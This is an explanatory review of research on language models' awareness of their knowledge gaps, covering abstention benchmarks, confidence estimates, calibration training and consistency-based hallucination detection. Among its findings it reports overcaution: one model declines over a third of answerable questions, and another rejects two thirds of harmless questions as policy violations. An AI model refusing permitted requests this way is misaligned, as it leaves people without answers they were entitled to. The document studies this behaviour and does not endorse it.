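Şenol and colleagues included a good control for the blacked-out documents by also testing models with the missing value restored. Models gave the value correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present, and declined to answer 96.6% of the matching questions when it was missing. They are evidently very good at noticing this kind of task gap. The other three kinds of question had no such control, so a model could do well on them by declining anything that sounded obscure.

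A model's score on withheld values was a poor predictor of its scores on the other kinds of question. Across the 14 models, scores on invented names correlated strongly with scores on recent events (0.95) and obscure facts (0.91). Scores on withheld values had almost no correlation with scores on invented names or obscure facts, and a weak negative correlation with scores on recent events. Nova Pro ranked first on withheld values and tenth on invented names, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on withheld values and first on invented names. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 14 models, four of them from one family. Still, they are direct evidence against using a test of task gaps to judge how well a model notices missing knowledge.

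The automatic rules for sorting replies were the weak point. Compared with human labels on a sample of 560 replies, they understated by an average of 14 percentage points how often models declined or hedged. The error was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the others, so the table probably exaggerates their lead. The four Claude models still had the top four overall scores under the human labels.

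Li and colleagues used very hard science and expert questions for the knowledge-boundary task of *AwarenessBench*, and tested 36 people as well as 18 models. Even the weakest human group beat the median model by 50.6% on "self-awareness", the category that includes this task. However, the human score for that category had only two parts, and the researchers set one of them, recognizing one's own writing, to 100%. On the other part, the knowledge-boundary task, a person who got every question wrong and admitted it each time would also score 100%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that people are better at finding gaps in what they know. The self-assessment also comes after the answer, so correctly admitting an error comes too late to prevent it.

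### When the more accurate model makes more errors

The most current results come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Every question has a definite answer, so a model that can't give it has a knowledge gap.

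Besides accuracy and the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), the firm reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. It is an estimate of how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the true one.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% right and a net score of 46. It was therefore wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If r is the share it got right, then

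r − 0.11(1 − r) = 0.54

which gives r = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The comparison looks like this (the figures are rounded):

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three, while Gemini 4 Carbon does so about one time in nine. On 1,000 questions, choosing Claude Fable 5.1 would bring about 94 more right answers and 174 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. By the penalty formula given earlier, this is the same as wanting an answer whenever it is at least 35% likely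 to be right. Someone writing a quiz might accept that threshold, but an agent about to change a live system should not.

Is Gemini 4 Carbon actually good at telling what it knows, or only cautious? That depends on how many of the declined questions it would have got right. Suppose it would score 68% if made to answer everything, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. By declining, it would then have avoided about 86% of its errors and given up about 14% of its right answers. A yes-or-no signal that good has an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published work. If its true knowledge is less than 68%, the signal is better still. If it is much more, the model is giving up a lot of correct answers. (This treats partial answers as if they were refusals.)

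The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. A year later, the best score was 54, on a set with fewer easy questions.

In three rankings by Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model was never the one with the lowest hallucination rate. When the benchmark appeared, Grok 4 was the most accurate and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. In November, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered around half.

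Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its general ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a widely followed score now gives some credit for declining to answer. But it gives no extra credit for declining the right questions, and a model that declined every question would get the full 5%.

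### Other reasons a model might decline

In summer 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed for the benchmark was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), which is tiny by current standards. It probably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, but it may well have also declined many it could have answered.

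In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 960 answerable questions with 240 that have no supported answer, either because they concern invented things or because they leave out necessary information. They tested nine open models on most of the set. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones, so its refusals don't show perfect self-knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and only 6% of the answerable ones. It got 48% of the answerable questions right, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B.

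Meng and colleagues call it "unnecessary" when a model declines an answerable question. That is too harsh, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Qwen3-8B may have declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong. Meng and colleagues would have had to make it answer those questions to find out, but they ran the test without the option to decline only on three other models.

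In their most worrying result, a simple classifier learned to tell the two sets of questions apart using only their words and letter sequences, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new questions. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable set. A language model could use the same clues, which real gaps in knowledge don't come with, so a high score might only mean that it recognizes made-up test questions by their wording.

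The prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. Llama-3-8B declined 11% of the unanswerable questions under the standard prompt and 73% under a shorter one that offered the same choices, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%. The model had the same knowledge under both prompts, so the 11% mostly measured its willingness to decline. The result also suggests that the model could already tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, possibly by their wording, but needed the right instruction to act on the difference.

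Training can change this willingness too. Ren and colleagues used only rewritten mathematics problems to train two small models to label uncertainty, and the models then did better on factual questions. Mathematics problems don't supply the facts a model lacks, so the models must have learned something more general. They may have learned to use an existing warning signal better, or they may have picked up a habit of declining in a certain style, and the higher scores alone don't show which.

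A model can correctly decline to describe an invented thing and still make false claims in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies of this kind and found other false claims in 11 of them, for example about related concepts. A refusal may also have nothing to do with what the model knows. Under the standard prompt in *Know2Guess*, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected 67% of all questions as policy violations, including harmless ones. The researchers counted these rejections separately, but a cruder test would have counted many of them as admissions of ignorance.

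Finally, the labels go out of date, because an event after one model's cutoff is ordinary knowledge for the next. Jung and Gonen checked their invented terms against text that ends in 2023, so someone may have coined one of them since. Şenol and colleagues had to assume the latest plausible cutoff for DeepSeek V4, which has no published one. Their "obscure" facts weren't always unknown either, since models answered 24% of them correctly and without qualification. Later models may also train on a benchmark's questions once it is published. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps some of its questions private. In its results, models do about equally well on the private and public questions, so leaked questions don't explain the gains of the past year.

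## Asking models to predict whether they will be right

Counting refusals shows how often a model declines to answer, but not how uncertain it was about the questions it answered. To estimate that uncertainty, researchers ask the model for a probability. They can ask before it answers how likely it is to succeed, or ask afterward how likely its answer is to be right.

Only a forecast made before the model starts can help it decide whether to attempt the task, look something up or ask. Judging a finished answer can prevent harm only if the answer is still a draft, such as a software patch that nobody has installed yet.

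### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, gave both questions their standard form. P(True) is the judgment made after answering. The model answers a question, is given the question again with its own answer labeled as a proposal, and has to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

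The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, predicted fairly well whether its own answers were right on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and programming. Answers it gave more than a 50% probability of being right, a measure called P(True), were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration a lot, but had less effect on how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones.

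The model's forecast is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they made 20 training examples labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", each containing the question but no answer. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, the ideal P(IK) is about 67%.

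How well P(IK) separated known from unknown questions (the AUROC) depended on what the model had trained on:

| Kind of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. Its calibration suffered more than its ability to rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly. On story completion, it gave every item a low score.

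P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. An agent could use this score to judge whether a lookup had found what it needed.

The models behind these results are now obsolete, and most had no post-training. P(IK) also isn't quite the model's own report, because it came from an output that the researchers had added and trained. Later researchers have mostly kept the two questions but asked models in plain words.

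### Token probabilities, ratings and bets

P(True) is a token probability, so measuring it requires access that companies often don't give to outsiders. The method works best when each possible answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. A verbal rating works with any model because the prompt just asks for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA. Each of four models picked an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to that option. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers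 from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they contained some different information. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict when a model would abstain.

A third method is to make the model bet. The idea comes from proper scoring rules, which *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) defines as rules under which a risk-neutral forecaster does best by stating its true belief. The Brier score is one. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, its expected Brier score is

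(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can change only the first part, which is zero when q = p. A bet at even odds reveals less, because accepting it shows only that the model estimates its chance of being right at above 50%.

The size of a model's bet might reveal more about whether its prediction is right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave three models a million imaginary coins each and let them bet up to 100,000 on whether another model would answer a math or logic question correctly. Predictions backed by 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, compared with 168 of the 170 backed by 40,000 or more.

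This result is less impressive than it looks, because the models were predicting other models' success and Todasco didn't ask them for percentages to compare with the stakes. The bankrolls also grew from 1 million coins to an average of 4.3 million before the last round, while accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Large bets were therefore probably more common in later rounds, when the models had learned which of the others were weak. Larger bets would then be right more often even if no model could tell which of its predictions within a round were more likely to be right.

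### Confidence after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, and found that their token probabilities had become much too extreme. Dividing the network's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed this. In a choice between two options, the correction lowers a probability of 95% to about 76%. It doesn't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

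Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, the trained model was right 53.9% of the time, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would get the same figures. Before the training, its ECE was 0.40 and its AUROC was 0.54, so its stated confidence was already a poor guide to whether it was right.

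Current commercial models vary more. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and things a model couldn't know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models stated the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and saying 25% each time.

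A model that gets 80% of questions right but always claims certainty scores 0.20, so a model can know a lot and still do worse than the guesser. The one human volunteer scored 0.105, but had internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison is loose. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a little, improving its score from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

Other tests have found both better and worse results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 0.13, although its accuracy was only 41%.

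In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), on the other hand, the newer GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98.5% confidence across 123 answers but got 83% of them right. In a version of the test with the evidence buried, it rated 118 answers at 90% or above and five below. Four of those five were wrong, but checking only answers below 90% would have missed 22 other errors. The confidence ratings from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more.

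These tests differ in their questions and prompts, so they don't establish a trend. But they show that good calibration on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict good calibration on another, much as with P(IK).

### Forecasts made before the attempt

All those models rated an answer they were giving, which is either right or wrong. A forecast should instead estimate how often the model will succeed, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. A model that samples its words partly at random may solve the same problem on some attempts and fail on others. If it succeeds 60 times in 100, the ideal forecast is 60%. By the formula above, even that forecast gets an average Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when graded against a single attempt. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 100 answers to each question and compared the forecast with the share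 that were right.

Three open models forecast how likely they were to answer correctly on seven datasets. On grade-school math, Qwen3-8B's forecasts missed by about 21 percentage points (root mean squared error). On SimpleQA's obscure facts, they missed by about 68 points, worse than picking forecasts at random. A small model knows few of those facts, so most of the error must be overconfidence. The stronger gpt-oss-20b missed by 16 points on the math and 43 on SimpleQA.

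Rescaling the forecasts using questions with known answers cut Qwen3-8B's error on SimpleQA to about 16 points. But giving every question the same low forecast might do nearly as well, and that wouldn't help an agent decide which facts to look up.

A reasoning model asked to predict whether it will solve a short problem can solve it in its hidden working before answering. To prevent this, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched reasoning off when they asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but Barkan and colleagues found no such trend for GPT or Llama models.

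The researchers also turned the forecasts into bets. A model received nine offers in a row to do a programming task, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed, and it could decline any offer. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, and accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve over the nine offers. It made more money because it became more selective, which made better use of its existing ability to tell which tasks it would fail.

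### Forecasts for long tasks

Barkan and colleagues found that models' predictions of success did not reliably improve as they worked through a task and learned more about it. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they failed. Only four of the ten models could tell their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step.

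Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro and had a second copy of the same model estimate the chance of success. The copy could read files but not run tests. Before the work it saw only the task and the code, during the work it saw the record so far, and afterwards it reviewed the patch. In one variant of the review, it had to look for bugs first. The table gives the average predicted success, with the AUROC in brackets.

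| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Predicted three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Predicted after the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Predicted after a bug hunt | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did. With only 100 tasks, the differences aren't statistically significant, and Barkan and colleagues' results don't consistently favor early estimates, so no stage is clearly the best. It is still surprising that seeing the finished patch helped so little, since the forecaster had to allow for whatever the other copy might do.

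An attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser suggests why. Before starting, the model correctly identified a gap in its knowledge. It gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was needing an exact identifier from Chromium's code without being able to look it up. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. An agent that had treated its first doubt as a reason to find the identifier might have succeeded.

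Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on the tasks that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on those that failed (38). Stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended tasks that went on to succeed.

Hunting for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates after the work, but part of the gain came from simply lowering the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, and a simple rescaling of its estimates from ordinary reviews would have calibrated them better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on bad patches, as they would if bug hunting helped the models tell good patches from bad, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

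The gap between predicted and actual success would also shrink as agents got better at the tasks, even if their knowledge of their own abilities did not improve. AUROC is therefore the better measure of that knowledge in later models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of correcting the numbers afterwards, developers can train a model to state better ones. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

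c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards being right, and the second is a Brier penalty. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out at

p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the highest average reward by stating q = p. That reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, ordinary training gives an average reward of 0.20, however confident the model sounds. RLCR gives an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.60 if it states 100%.

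The first term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but as the penalty it would count so heavily against uncertainty that a correctly calibrated 50% answer would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

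Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

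RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. It halved the error on unfamiliar ones, but the remaining error was large. The RLCR model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the other model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

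The HotpotQA result is partly about task gaps, because the researchers removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A model could learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing without learning anything about its own knowledge. The other datasets, which include trivia and SimpleQA, are better evidence on knowledge gaps, and AUROC on them rose to 0.68.

The dispute over penalties left open whether this kind of training improves the warning signal or only how it is reported. In the model trained for correctness alone, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than RLCR's stated confidence. So that model had a usable signal even though its stated confidence was always complete certainty, and on familiar questions RLCR may have taught little more than honest reporting. On the other datasets, the token probabilities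 reached an AUROC of only 0.60, so RLCR seems to have improved the signal there.

Related methods differ in what they reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier penalty to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence token. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to the truth. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the penalty formula described earlier to teach the model to answer or decline at a stated threshold. RLCR lets whoever uses the confidence number choose the threshold. That suits agents better because the harm from a mistake varies between actions. But in RLCR as tested, the model gives the number after its answer, so an agent would have to hold back the action until it had stated its confidence.

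### Is stated confidence only imitation?

Models learn from human writing, in which people express more confidence in some kinds of statements than in others. A model could therefore give a plausible probability by imitating this pattern, without using any information about its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining is a form of human imitation, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

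Models' confidence estimates modestly predict their errors, but a model could produce such estimates by imitating how people judge a question's difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a pair of 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They measured P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on trivia that only it got right and 41% on trivia that only the second got right. The second model's averaged 48% on trivia that only it got right and 41% on trivia that only the first got right. The estimates therefore partly reflected what each model knew, but they seem to have depended mostly on the questions themselves.

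Models' actions provide better evidence against pure imitation. The choices in Barkan and colleagues' contracts were consistent with the stated probabilities, allowing for some risk aversion. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on medical diagnosis. One prompt asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and a separate prompt asked it to choose an action. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but treats only one group, and the treated patients turn out to be ill more often, then the model had information that it left out of its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such omissions, although they were small for the strongest models.

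For deciding what to check, whether a confidence score predicts errors matters more than where it comes from. But a score learned from how questions sound would fail on false beliefs about ordinary-looking things. For example, it would be low for the birthday of a minor official but high for an item that is in most versions of a game and missing from the one being played.

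## Checking a model's answers against one another

Researchers can also look for gaps by comparing several of a model's answers to the same question, without asking how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues got three different dates when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong, whatever the real date was.

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, so repeating a question can reveal that the model is missing a fact. Asking related questions, such as what a rule is and how it applies to a particular case, can reveal that the model's knowledge is inconsistent.

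### Repeating the question

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software running it picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this randomness to look for false statements. Their method needs only the model's text, so it works on chatbots whose internals are secret:

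1. The model writes a passage at temperature 0.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 samples and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5.
4. The average of the 20 scores is the sentence's score. The closer it is to 1, the more likely the sentence is false.

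The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The method scored 93.4 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct. Scoring sentences at random would give 73.0, and the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities got 87.5.

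Some of that success came from passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely. When the researchers excluded those passages and looked only for completely made-up sentences, the method scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scoring.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but one comparison is still useful. When the researchers checked each passage against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the model's other samples, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Checking against a reference text therefore worked better than self-comparison when one was available.

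### Counting meanings instead of wordings

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A measure of disagreement should ignore that kind of difference. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this by grouping answers before measuring how spread out they were. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, as judged by GPT-3.5. The simplest version of their measure then takes p, the share of answers in each group, and computes

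semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which year a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, and they give 0 whether the bridge opened in that year or not.

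The main version of Farquhar and colleagues' method weights each group of answers by the model's token probabilities, but simply counting the answers in each group worked about equally well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a version of P(True). The models were early ones from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, so these results are also dated, although 0.79 is still in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work.

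The procedure can group answers incorrectly. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Checking longer texts takes an extra step, because two biographies can include different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 separate claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim.

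Semantic entropy is evidence that a warning signal exists, but not that the model can report it. The signal appears only when a procedure outside the model samples, groups and compares its answers. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models know more about their ignorance than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

### Errors that come back every time

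Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one sample and a similar but wrong one in the next. They say the method doesn't help with errors a model learned from false training data, because the model repeats those.

The more likely a model is to give a particular wrong answer, the less likely its samples are to disagree and reveal the error. If the model gives that answer with probability 0.5, the chance that ten samples all repeat it is about 0.1%. The chance rises to 11% at a probability of 0.8, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99.

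In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors, even if it still caught inconsistent errors equally well.

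Tan and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Their semantic entropy is about zero, and no right answer can score lower than zero. Since ties count half, the AUROC can hardly be above 0.5. The result for P(True), which asks the model whether its answer was true, is more informative because the definition doesn't determine it. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on the same errors, so the model sometimes rated a wrong answer as doubtful even though it gave that answer every time.

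Estimates of how often models repeat the same error across samples depend on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that 68.4% of errors recurred across ten samples, but they counted only errors in which the model's average token probability was at least 0.95. The estimates also depend on temperature, because lowering it makes the same model look more consistent.

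Post-training may make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The base models each made between 38 and 104 of these high-confidence errors, while the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives a second, quite different count for some models, such as 924 instead of 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. Methods applied when the model answers, including repeated sampling, removed at most about 8% of these errors when 97% of the right answers had to be kept.

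Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The lower figure can't hold for post-trained models generally, because the models in Farquhar and colleagues' main test were all post-trained and averaged 0.79. Huang and colleagues seem to have drawn the samples for high-confidence errors, where a model's answers vary least in meaning, and they used a lower temperature.

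Some researchers nevertheless treat consistency as knowledge. *KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into "known" and "unknown" by semantic entropy, to train a model only on what it hasn't learned. If the model gave the same false answer every time, this procedure would count the question as known and leave it out of the new training data.

### Errors that rest on earlier errors

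A false premise in a plan can also make wrong answers consistent with one another, because the model reads its own earlier text when it writes the next step. If a biography has already wrongly called someone a chemist, samples of the next sentence may all say that she worked in a laboratory.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later false claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858).

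The comparison includes only false claims, so it doesn't fully support Chakrabarti's conclusion that such detectors cannot catch errors of this kind. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, the measure could still rank true and false claims correctly. But a fixed warning threshold would miss more of the later errors, so it makes sense to test each premise in a new conversation without the plan.

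Agents have the same difficulty across the steps of a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent can be well calibrated at each step but poorly calibrated for the whole task. Suppose two steps each have a 90% chance of being right. The chance that both are right is 81% if their errors are independent, 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

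### Asking a different model

When a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, a second model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent.

Other results are less encouraging because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would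 agree a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so two of the best models may be less independent than one would hope.

These figures differ partly because the 87% and 97% are for questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% is for all the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, and their writers often make one of them tempting.

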